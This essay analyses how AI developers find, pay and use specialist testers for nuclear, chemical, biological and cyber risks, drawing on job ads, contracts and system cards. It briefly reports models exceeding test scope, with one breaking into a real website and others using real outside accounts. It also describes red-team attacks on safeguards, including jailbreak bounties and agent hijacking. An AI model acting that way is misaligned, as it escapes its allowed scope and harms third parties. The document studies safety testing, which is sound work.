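Whether chemistry has too few specialists therefore depends on what the tester has to judge. An experienced synthetic chemist can probably tell whether a model's route to an ordinary compound makes sense, and there are thousands of synthetic chemists. Few people could judge the stages of weapons work that have no civilian counterpart, and most of them work for governments, so the main obstacle for those stages is getting permission.

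### Nuclear work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 15,000 nuclear engineers in the United States, and many of them work on power reactors or naval propulsion. The three national laboratories responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, together employ roughly 40,000 people, including administrators, technicians, security staff and scientists who work on energy, computing and other civilian subjects. The number who can design a weapon is not public, but Dennis's estimate of 50 capable designers at the height of the Cold War suggests that they are a tiny fraction of the staff.

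Retirement is shrinking the group further. The United States conducted its last nuclear explosive test in September 1992. A designer who was 30 then is now 64, so nearly everyone who has seen a full test of their own design has retired or soon will. Their successors have learned from computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the older designers.

Even a developer that found one of these specialists could not simply hire them to test a model. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret called Restricted Data, and the 1954 Act that replaced it kept the category. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the material they need. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists unless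 the government has declassified it. The government interprets this rule as covering even what a private citizen works out from published physics.

The government relied on this reading in 1979, when it persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had used open sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never finally decided whether the rule is constitutional. A company that publishes or stores a model's answers about nuclear weapon design would still take a legal risk that it doesn't take when testing a model on virology.

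People may see Restricted Data only if they have the right clearance and need the information for their work, and they must keep it secret after they leave. Suppose an AI developer hires a retired weapons designer to probe its model, and the model produces a weapon design. If the retiree says the design would work, that confirms a secret to people without clearances. Explaining why it wouldn't work, or scoring it out of four, could reveal as much. The Department of Energy tells people with clearances not to comment on the accuracy of classified information even when it is already public. A university physicist without a clearance can speak more freely, but doesn't know whether the design would work.

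A full test therefore requires testers with clearances, a copy of the model on a classified computer system, and a government agency willing to provide both. Testing is limited by government permission as well as by the number of specialists. Training more physicists wouldn't help unless the government cleared them, and a higher fee wouldn't allow a retired weapons designer to discuss classified work.

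In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where the agency's specialists tested whether it could create or worsen nuclear risks. The detailed findings are not public.

The agency also shared some of its expertise with people who had no clearance, by drawing up a list of signs that a conversation is about nuclear weapons and not, for example, nuclear power or medicine. The list is controlled but unclassified, so Anthropic's engineers could use it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. In a preliminary trial on a few hundred artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised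 no false alarms.

A few cleared specialists can protect many conversations this way, because they have to write the list only once. The classifier detects what users ask about, but it can't measure how much the model knows, so each new model would need another classified test.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, dismissed Anthropic's assurance that Claude won't help to build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". Khlaaf argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a good argument against the fear that a model might recite a secret, but a weaker one against the possibility that it could work one out from published physics, as the government believed Morland had done. The agency's tests may have settled which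 of these is closer to the truth for the version of Claude it examined, but the public can't see the results.

An arrangement like this also depends on good relations with the government. Early in 2026 Anthropic broke with the Defense Department over the possible use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The NNSA belongs to a different department, but a dispute like this could still disrupt nuclear testing more easily than biological testing, because a developer can hire virologists itself but can get a full nuclear test only from the government.

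In October 2026, DeepMind advertised for a nuclear specialist to assess how much AI models could help nuclear weapons spread. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*, the work must be "demonstrably unclassified", and DeepMind would prefer someone who can devise "dual use science proxies for weapons topics". These proxies are problems from open science that require some of the same skills as weapons work. DeepMind also prefers experience at large laser facilities, which fits this approach because scientists there study some of the relevant physics openly.

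If a model fails at the proxy tasks, it probably couldn't do the real task either. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model might excel at the unclassified physics and still lack something that only weapons designers know. People with clearances are best able to judge which proxies come closest to the real task, but they may not be free to explain their choice. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are probably easier to test for, because much more of the relevant knowledge is open and civilian experts in radiation safety have it.

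### Cyber

Cybersecurity is by far the largest of the four professions. ISC2, an association that certifies security workers, estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worked in the field worldwide and that organisations needed another 4.8 million to protect themselves properly. Employers and journalists often quote the second number as proof of a shortage, but it is not the number of jobs that organisations had the money to fill. In the same survey, security workers named tight budgets as the leading cause of understaffing. The following year ISC2 published no estimate of the shortfall, because respondents were more worried about missing skills than about the number of staff.

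Figures for the United States are more reliable but no more specific. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 182,800 information security analysts in 2024, with median pay of $124,910. Most of them defend systems by watching for intrusions, managing who can log in to what, and checking that their employer meets security rules. The official job classification puts penetration testers in a catch-all group with other computer occupations, so there is no official count of them.

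Penetration testing covers a wide range of ability. Much of it consists of spending a week or two searching a client's network for known weaknesses with standard tools. This takes skill, but finding an undiscovered flaw in a well-defended browser or operating system and turning it into a reliable attack takes a different skill. People who do this second kind of work tend to specialise further, so someone who has spent ten years on browsers may be a novice at industrial control systems or mobile phones. A developer that wants a judgment on all of these needs several people, each from a small group that nobody has counted.

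Judging the models' work also takes more skill as the models improve. When models could solve only student exercises, any competent penetration tester could grade their work. When GPT-6 Astra first broke into a browser in OpenAI's test, an average security analyst could have confirmed that the attack ran, but far fewer could have said that the copy of the browser being tested was an easier target than the public version, or how the attack compared with the work of the best human attackers.

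People at this level have lucrative alternatives. In October 2025 Apple raised its top standard reward for reporting a chain of flaws in its products to $2 million, and bonuses can take the total above $5 million. Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed flaws, offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way to break into an iPhone. Very few people collect such sums, and a researcher may work for months and find nothing. But the sums show how much the rarest offensive skills can be worth, and the median security salary is a poor guide to what a developer would have to pay for them.

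Qualified cyber specialists exist, but they can often earn more in other jobs than by testing AI models. A developer with enough money can outbid most other employers, though some specialists work for intelligence agencies or armed forces that don't allow them to be outside testers, whatever the pay. Cyber has no equivalent of the Restricted Data rules in nuclear work, so a private researcher without a clearance can find a flaw, show that it works and explain why to a developer. Thousands of people have learned these skills outside government.

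### Testing posts and enforcement posts

Developers' recent job advertisements show which specialists they want and what they will pay. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had 32 openings for roles meant to prevent misuse of its models, with pay in the mid to upper $200,000s. Some of these roles dealt with radiological and nuclear harms or with chemicals and explosives, but others dealt with financial scams and cybercrime, so fewer than 32 were for weapons specialists.

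The posts were also mostly for a different job from testing. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted enforcement analysts, who keep people from using its AI to build weapons, run scams or commit cybercrime. An enforcement analyst typically works on a model that is already in use, and has to recognise dangerous intentions quickly across many conversations, decide whether a suspicious conversation or account breaks the rules, and choose what to do about it. A tester tries to find out what a model can do, or whether its safeguards hold, ideally before anyone outside the company can use it, and may spend days judging whether a single plan would work.

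Testing and enforcement jobs overlap. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the hiring by saying that such experts "stress-test our systems" before a model goes live. OpenAI's biosafety red teaming specialist belongs to a team that investigates abuse, although the post mainly involves testing. The specialist also runs a bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, and makes the final decision on how serious each reported biological risk is. Both kinds of job draw on the same limited group of people, so a nuclear engineer who becomes an enforcement analyst makes the product safer but is no longer free to test the next model.

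| Post | Main work | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, nuclear specialist (October 2026) | Testing | $174,000–$252,000, plus 15% bonus |
| Google DeepMind, chemist, 12-month contract | Testing | $166,000–$244,000, plus bonus and equity |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming specialist | Testing and running a bounty programme | $158,400–$320,000, plus equity |
| OpenAI, researcher on biological and chemical risks (July 2026) | Building tests and safeguards | $295,000–$445,000 |
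| Anthropic, policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives (March 2026) | Setting policy | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Anthropic, enforcement analysts (July 2026) | Enforcement | Mid to upper $200,000s |

The policy manager's post fits neither category exactly. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) described the job as helping Anthropic train Claude. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company asked for at least five years of experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, along with knowledge of dirty bombs.

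DeepMind's posts are more clearly about testing. Besides the specialist it sought in October, it has advertised for a nuclear engineer on a two-year contract to create and run radiological and nuclear evaluations. DeepMind compared this work to writing exams, except that models take them. For the October post, it wanted a PhD in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent practical experience. Applicants also had to have collaborated with a US government laboratory and to know the policy on subjects such as arms control or maintaining the nuclear stockpile. Experience in AI safety was preferred but not required, as it was for DeepMind's chemist and OpenAI's biosafety specialist.

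Companies' totals for safety staff don't show how many of these specialists they have. Axios reported that Anthropic employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google's AI responsibility team had 90 people when the company decided in 2026 to move it from DeepMind to its global affairs division. According to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), the team assesses chemical, biological and nuclear threats among other risks of Google's Gemini models. It is unclear how many of the 90 are chemists or nuclear engineers.

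### Do vacancies show a shortage?

These advertisements may show only that the companies are growing. A company that doubles its safety team will advertise many posts even if it fills each of them within a week. To distinguish growth from a shortage, we would need to know how many people applied, how long each post stayed open and whether the company had to lower its requirements. None of the advertisements includes this information.

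Pay gives the objection some support. If nuclear specialists were much scarcer than chemists, DeepMind might offer them much more, but its nuclear salary range is only $8,000 higher at both ends. However, DeepMind may use standard salary bands that don't respond much to scarcity, and the nuclear post does not require the rarest expertise. OpenAI's pay also gives some support, as there is no sign that it had to raise its offer for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. The press put the top of the range at $455,000 in March 2026, and Axios put it at $445,000 in July.

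OpenAI's two posts differ in pay far more than DeepMind's do. OpenAI wants its biosafety specialist to have at least eight years of technical experience with CBRN risks and offers at most $320,000. The researcher, who has to build systems that evaluate and reduce such risks on a large scale, can earn $125,000 more. Part of the gap may reflect seniority. The gap would also make sense if weapons expertise alone were easier to find than weapons expertise combined with the ability to build AI tests, a combination that the Frontier Model Forum called scarce.

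A field can also grow and have a shortage at the same time, because demand can rise faster than people can train, even where specialists were once plentiful. Biology and cyber can draw new testers from large professions, so rapid hiring there could be mostly growth. In nuclear work, a new specialist needs years of training and often a clearance, and employers already compete for the existing specialists. In September 2026, for example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory had an opening for a *Nonproliferation Nuclear Engineer Postdoctoral Researcher*, whose work would be largely for the NNSA and the Department of Energy. A month later, DeepMind sought much the same kind of person.

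When a company wins that competition, the total number of specialists stays the same. Axios concluded that talent was moving to the private sector instead of government. This could make full testing for nuclear risks harder, because only government can run the classified part and it needs its own staff to do it. Hiring by developers can also leave fewer specialists for outside testing organisations, because someone on a developer's payroll cannot assess that developer independently and is unlikely to be free to work for its rivals.

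## How developers recruit, contract and pay specialists

AI developers employ some of the specialists they need, but few can keep an expert in every field on staff all year. They find the rest through individual consultants, specialist firms, university groups, government bodies, marketplaces that supply scientists by the hour, and contests with cash prizes. These channels differ in who chooses the specialists, what they may see, how much they earn and who receives the findings. The arrangement also depends on why the developer wants an outsider.

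### Filling a gap or checking the developer

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, assessors examine the developer's completed testing. They might rerun some of it, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or check the reasoning from the results to the safety claim. They need a nearly identical copy of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules to rerun a test, but can review one mainly from documents. In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods or attack the safeguards, so they need to use the model themselves, sometimes in a version with little safety training. In supplementation, the developer uses outside expertise or labour for its own testing, for instance to design a test in a field its staff don't know or to get through a busy period.

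Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier, has no chemist and hires one to write 50 questions and grade Heron's answers. This improves the test, but nobody outside the company has checked the conclusion that Heron is safe. The company decided what the test should cover, which version of Heron to use and what score would count as alarming. To have that conclusion checked, it would need a second chemist, because the one who wrote the questions is poorly suited to review the test. It would have to show the second chemist the questions, the answers and its reasoning, and accept that this chemist might find the whole test irrelevant.

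A company that says it "worked with outside experts in chemistry" could mean either arrangement. Doing both properly requires at least two people in each field, who are easy to find in cyber but hard to find in the fields with the fewest specialists.

### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI began by hiring individuals. In early 2022 it engaged outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). It then assembled a larger group for GPT-4, which CSET put at 50 academics and experts. One of them was Andrew White, a chemical engineer who was paid for his work on the model, according to the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023).

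The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most had earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 worked on similar terms, OpenAI bought 500 to 2,000 hours of expert time for $50,000 to $200,000. Only part of this work concerned weapons or cyberattacks, because the group also included teachers and lawyers and examined issues such as plagiarism and financial crime.

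Later in 2023, OpenAI put out an open call for a standing Red Teaming Network so that it would not have to find new people before every major release. The call listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, biology, physics and cybersecurity, as well as economics, child safety and linguistics. Nuclear engineering was not listed, though OpenAI said the list was incomplete. Applicants did not need experience with AI, but they did need demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, an interest in AI safety and "no conflicts of interest", which the call did not define.

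Joining the network did not guarantee work. OpenAI admitted members on a rolling basis and contacted those who suited a particular project. It said it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, so someone who had tested one model might not hear about the next. Members who took part signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI paid them for their time at a rate it did not publish. Between projects, members could discuss general methods with each other, and they could still publish their own research and take other jobs.

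The time commitment could be as little as five hours a year, which suits a scientist with a full-time job, especially one whose employer allows only a little outside work. It suits the testing less well, because someone who has never used a language model seriously could spend much of that time learning how to get a good answer out of it.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, once OpenAI has picked its testers, its staff set the initial priorities because they have seen the early test results. The testers then narrow or widen those priorities. OpenAI also decides which version of the model to provide. A version without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities early, but it may be awkward to use if its training is unfinished, and the findings may be out of date by release. The released product gives the most realistic picture of the safeguards, but the public already has access to it by then.

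Testers use the ordinary product, a programming interface that lets them send many prompts at once, or a special platform that displays several answers side by side. They usually record each prompt and answer, the kind of risk, how serious it is and why they think so. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether to change the model's behaviour. They can also turn the prompts into an automated test, which lets OpenAI reuse a few hours of a specialist's work on later models without calling the specialist back.

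Besides any payment, testers get to use a model before their competitors do. Ahmad and colleagues warned that this early access could give testers an unfair advantage in research or business.

OpenAI does not appear to have recruited for the network since applications closed on 1 December 2023. It said afterwards that it might hold further rounds "in the near future", but in November 2026 its page still listed applications as closed. *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI's later invitation to safety researchers, still named the network as part of the company's testing process. OpenAI also used outside red teamers on GPT-6 Astra in 2026, but it is unclear whether any came from the 2023 network.

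### What OpenAI uses now

OpenAI has since relied heavily on outside organisations. In late 2025 it sorted its work with outside assessors into independent evaluations by other laboratories, reviews of its methods, and expert probing. The first two correspond roughly to the Forum's categories of robustness and confirmation. Expert probing is closer to supplementation, because OpenAI uses the specialists' ratings in its own assessment of the model, but OpenAI still counts it as third-party assessment.

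When OpenAI hires an organisation to test a model, that organisation chooses the individual testers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a manual assessment by the non-profit's employees, who had expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics. SecureBio received both a version without safeguards and the version that OpenAI planned to launch. On one sensitive task, the version without safeguards set a new high score, while the launch version refused. An assessor with access only to the launch version would have learned that the safeguard worked, but not how capable the model was without it.

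The security company Irregular tests OpenAI's models on cyber challenges it designs, some of which involve real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for Astra on the hard challenges of this kind, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Irregular could compare the models because it had tested both on the same challenges. A developer that hired a different consultant for each release would find it harder to get such a comparison.

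OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline. It pays in money, free use of its models or both, and says payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish. They may start work well before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI also buys red teaming as a commercial service. The head of Haize Labs, one of the companies that tested GPT-4o, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid for the work.

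OpenAI said in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it was giving evaluators specific guidance on elicitation, a skill that domain specialists often lack. It also asks capability testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because a simpler set-up can make a model look weaker than it is. A larger computing budget can also improve performance, by up to 59% when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models produce ten times as much text in a simulated cyberattack. A virologist working alone probably wouldn't know any of this. The developer's guidance therefore makes a specialist's test stronger, but an assessor who follows it closely is less likely to try something the developer hasn't thought of.

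Outside testers may soon face stricter entry requirements. In summer 2026 Irregular ran hacking exercises that were meant to be offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. One fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website. In a separate incident at AISI, models, including one from OpenAI, used real outside accounts and services while attacking a simulated network. OpenAI (2026) responded with a review of how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it lowers safeguards for them, and what isolation and monitoring it expects. If the review leads to tougher conditions, organisations that can run a secure test environment will meet them more easily than independent consultants or small university groups.

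OpenAI still issues open calls, though for other kinds of work. In April 2026, it invited outside researchers to apply for a safety fellowship lasting from September to the following February (OpenAI, 2026). The priority areas include severe misuse, but the fellowship is for research rather than for testing a particular model before release.

### Amazon's contractors, field by field

For its Nova models, Amazon instead hired a separate contractor for each kind of weapon. It chose partners for the first Nova models based on their standing in the industry, their contributions to government and industry standards, and their earlier or parallel work for other AI developers (Amazon, 2025). The last criterion favours firms that already have such clients. Amazon kept cyber testing in house.

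| Model | Field | Tester | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Nova models | Biology | Deloitte's evaluation team, formerly the company Gryphon Scientific | Graded answers to 30 questions for scientific accuracy and usefulness to an attacker, then probed the worrying ones further |
| First Nova models | Chemistry | Gomes Group, Carnegie Mellon University | Ran automated tests on 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals, plus two exercises by hand |
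| First Nova models | Radiological and nuclear | Nemesys Insights | Had eight specialists in two teams draw up plans for two scenarios over six hours, then ran scored prompts and uplift studies |
| Nova Premier (2025) | Biology | Nemesys Insights | Had three specialists blind-score answers to 120 prompts |
| Nova 2.0 Lite (2026) | All four CBRN fields | Nemesys Insights | Ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants |

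The contractors' results are hard to compare because Deloitte's specialists judged written answers, while those working with Nemesys made plans themselves. Reassuring results from both would not mean that the model was equally safe in biology and nuclear work.

The Gomes Group, which studies how to use AI in chemical research, automated much of its testing. One test covered the "NFPA diamond", an American label that shows how toxic, flammable or reactive a substance is. It used 1,810 prompts, five for each of the 362 common chemicals. The correct answers are standard safety information, so a computer can mark the responses without a weapons expert, which makes the test cheap to repeat. The test therefore reveals little about weapons risk, although its prompt count is the largest number in Amazon's account of its chemistry testing. The group's work on the 39 hazardous chemicals, which included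 chemical warfare agents, was more relevant to that risk.

All three contractors reported their findings to Amazon, which used them to revise the models during development. Amazon did not disclose their fees or how long they worked. This was mostly what the Forum calls supplementation, because Amazon was buying expertise to extend its own red teaming.

Nemesys's role then grew to include biology in Amazon's assessment of its Nova Premier model (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). The model answered 78 of the 120 prompts directly, including 44 that the specialists had said it should definitely not answer. They scored the direct answers at 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's biological threshold.

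Amazon also described Nemesys as an independent auditor. In that role, the firm reviewed results and scoring rules to verify Amazon's internal findings. Amazon sent its outside assessors prompts with the model's answers and asked for a final view on whether the model was safe to release. An assessor who sees only a finished answer can judge whether it is dangerous, but cannot ask a follow-up question that might have produced a worse one. Nemesys was also filling a gap in the testing it was checking, so it could review Amazon's own benchmarks independently, but not the 120 prompts it had selected itself.

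Amazon used a similar arrangement for Nova 2.0 Lite, with a much larger study. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemesys found the model below the overall CBRN threshold. However, the model gave participants meaningful uplift in the radiological field, improving the scientific and technical parts of their plans. Amazon then strengthened its filters and monitoring for those topics. Supplementation by an outside specialist firm can lead to such fixes even when it isn't an independent check. Amazon did not say how many of the nearly 800 participants were specialists. A study of that size would normally consist mostly of non-specialists, with experts designing the tasks and judging the results.

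The firm Amazon first hired for radiological and nuclear risks was by then assessing all four CBRN fields. A single contractor is simpler to manage and can use the same method for every field, which would make the fields easier to compare. But Amazon no longer gets the variety of approaches it had with three contractors.

### Government institutes

When a government institute tests a model, the developer and the institute agree on what the institute may see, and the institute chooses which of its staff do the testing. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic arranged equivalent classified testing for nuclear weapons risk with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

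OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. From May 2025, an AISI team with expertise in biosecurity and AI red teaming attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual protections on request so the team could test the others separately, and suspended the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

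AISI and OpenAI met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would fix it, and AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, and an attack that got past all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the team was developing it. A member of the 2023 network who gave five hours in a year could not have completed one such cycle.

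CAISI's work shows the value of combining skills in one team. It found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. A conventional penetration tester might have stopped there, but CAISI's specialists combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

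OpenAI mentions no payment to either institute. The governments gain knowledge of the newest models, and OpenAI gains national security expertise that it could not easily hire. The same institute can test models for several developers, so a few specialists can serve more than one company. In the July 2026 evaluation that went wrong, AISI was testing models from OpenAI and at least one other laboratory. But the agreements are voluntary, so the depth of a test depends on how much access the developer is willing to give.

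### Payment by the question and by the hour

Writing test questions takes the least commitment of any of these jobs and requires no access to a model. When SecureBio recruited biologists to write and review questions about practical laboratory problems, it required at least one year of graduate-level laboratory research, so a doctoral student could qualify. OpenAI asks its biosafety specialist for eight years of experience, but SecureBio's job is much narrower, and a student who has spent a year getting one technique to work may know exactly how it goes wrong.

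SecureBio recruited specialists directly and through referrals. It paid $200 for each referred specialist who supplied at least five questions good enough to keep. Contributors earned a fee for each completed question, could contribute as few as one, and could choose between anonymity and public acknowledgement. Those who contributed much more might become co-authors of the resulting paper. SecureBio withheld the questions from AI developers to keep them out of training data, and did not let contributors use language models to draft them. The test was primarily for governments and non-governmental organisations.

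In its terms, SecureBio advised people whose employers forbid paid side work to check the fine print, because many such rules exempt small amounts of time or money. It offered to discuss another form of acknowledgement with anyone who could not accept any payment.

These rules exclude more specialists from long jobs than from short ones. Suppose SecureBio approaches 100 suitable virologists. Forty may take any outside work, 30 may do so up to a limit on hours or earnings, and 30 may not take paid work. For a job of writing five questions, 70 are available. For a month of expert probing, perhaps only 40 are. If ten of the barred virologists agreed to write questions unpaid, 80 would be available for the short job, but few people would work unpaid for a month in return for an acknowledgement. Waiving the fee also doesn't help if the employer is worried about confidentiality. Some scientists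 who are exempt from the rules will also decline because they haven't read them closely.

Commercial marketplaces such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI have made a business of this kind of piecework. They recruit scientists, doctors and other professionals, check their credentials, and supply them to AI developers by the hour or the task. Most of the work is writing and grading material to train models. Scientists deliver it to the marketplace and may not know which developer will receive it. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon credits a marketplace with any of the weapons testing described here.

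Marketplaces could reach far more scientists than a developer could through its own contacts, but their usual quality controls don't transfer well to weapons testing. Amazon's technical report describes these controls for a simple task, comparing AI-generated videos. An outside vendor trained the annotators with written guidelines, experts checked 5–10% of each batch, and a majority of three annotators settled each comparison. The vendor would need another virologist to spot-check a virologist's work, and a majority vote is risky when one of the three knows the technique and the other two are guessing. If the same scientists write training material one month and test questions the next, they might also reuse a favourite problem, and the model would then score well on something it had already seen.

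### Bounties

A bounty programme pays for results instead of time. In April 2026 OpenAI opened applications for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). The programme offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of trusted biological red teamers and considered new applicants until late June. Participants tested the model only in the Codex desktop application. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial successes, and all findings were confidential.

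OpenAI's bounty tests the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. Participants need less expertise in biology than it might seem, because OpenAI wrote the questions. Bounties can therefore bring in many more people to attack safeguards, but they do not add to the number of biologists, who still have to judge the answers.

The prize is also small for professionals. $25,000 would pay for 250 hours at the $100 an hour that GPT-4's testers earned. But a participant with a one-in-fifty chance of winning would earn only $500 on average, or five hours' pay, and those who lose may get nothing. Security researchers often accept such odds because publishing a discovery builds their reputation, but the confidentiality rule removes much of that benefit. The programme probably appeals most to people who enjoy the challenge, care about the risk or hope to join OpenAI's trusted list for later work.

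## How limited expert time restricts the depth of testing

After finding specialists, a developer still has to decide how much of their time to use. The depth of a test depends on six things that anyone with the records could check: the number of specialists, the hours each spent, the attack stages they covered, the fields they covered, whether they retested after the model changed, and how closely their ratings agreed.

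Few testers publish enough to fill in the whole list. SecureBio came closest when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three of its biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in total, or roughly seven hours each, questioning two pre-release versions of the model, and they covered only biology. They compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but differences in safeguards made a direct comparison difficult. They also described their impressions instead of giving scores, so nobody can calculate how far they agreed.

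A developer with limited specialist time has to choose between more experts and more hours from each. With 80 hours, it could use ten people for eight hours each or two people for 40 hours each. Ten people would better show how much expert opinions vary, but only the two would have time to work through a plan that takes 16 hours to write. The Soviet and American weapons veterans whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed changed their minds about how easy a weapon was to make only after working through the process step by step, so hours per person may matter as much as the number of people. More time doesn't guarantee a good test, since even a large panel can spend weeks on a badly chosen task.

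### What the 2026 system cards report

The table compares tests of 2026 models in which human specialists took part directly. "No figure" means the published account contains no number.

| Model and field | Specialists | Hours each | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, biology | More than 12 | No figure | Developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4 | Median 2; two gave 3 and none gave 4 |
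| Claude Mythos Preview, chemistry | 2 | No figure | Same exercise | Similar to biology; no separate scores |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, biology | No figure | No figure | Same exercise | Median 2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, chemistry | 3 | No figure | Same exercise | Two gave 3 and one gave 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, crop disease | 5 biologists, paired with language model experts | 16 | Planned a defence against an engineered crop disease | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |
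| GPT-5.5, biology (outside assessor) | 3 | About 7 | Questioned the model freely | Strong scientific reasoning, frequent refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology (outside assessor) | No figure | No figure | Assessed the model by hand and reviewed its best answer to a sensitive task | Unclear whether that answer would work in practice |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber (in-house) | No figure | No figure | Supervised the model's attacks on a browser and an operating system | Both attacks succeeded |
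| GPT-6 Astra, cyber (outside assessor) | No figure | No figure | Ran 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Model solved 86, but beat no fully hardened target |

The biggest gap in the reporting is how many hours experts spent on testing. Anthropic reported a 16-hour limit for participants in its uplift trials of Mythos Preview, but they were PhD biologists with no weapons background. It gave no hours for its expert panel, and for the second trial it said only that "multiple" outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic therefore documented time best for the people who would be easiest to replace.

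Chemistry gets less attention than biology. Anthropic used two chemists for Mythos Preview and three for the later Mythos 5.1. OpenAI puts biology and chemistry in one risk category, but all ten evaluations it listed there for Astra were biological. It said it uses the biological results as an indicator for both because biological threats could be more severe. Neither company's card has a row for nuclear weapons, which developers can test fully only with a government's help. The table also leaves out Anthropic's cyber tests, which the company reports separately from its weapons thresholds.

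Google DeepMind isn't in the table because its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is several months older than the other documents. That report treats CBRN and cybersecurity as two of its four main risk domains. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological tests for Google DeepMind, which is broader coverage than either rival's 2026 weapons tests. But a company could be listed as running all four kinds of test with one specialist in each field, or with none if it used only published question sets.

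Tests also differ in which stages of an attack they cover. Anthropic's panel for Mythos Preview followed the whole process from the first idea to dissemination. OpenAI concentrates on laboratory work, which it considers one of the main bottlenecks for novices. One of its question sets covers all five stages that OpenAI distinguishes, but it has only 60 questions, an average of 12 per stage.

Developers don't always repeat tests that involve people when a model changes. Anthropic ran its expert panel and uplift trials on an earlier version of Mythos Preview because these tests take longer. It then used automated tests to check that the released version had comparable abilities. This is reasonable if the automated tests measure everything that matters, but the company's use of an expert panel suggests that they don't. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added that it may omit uplift trials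 for models that do not advance the frontier. OpenAI drew on earlier laboratory studies when it assessed Astra and said that further studies might change its conclusion.

The three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed about as much as the scale allows. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third found it no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. Each rated a scenario they had developed with the model, and three ratings are too few to tell whether the third chemist chose a harder problem, wrote worse prompts or applied a stricter standard. If Anthropic had hired only two of the three, there is a one-in-three chance that it would have picked the pair who agreed, and readers would not have known about the disagreement.

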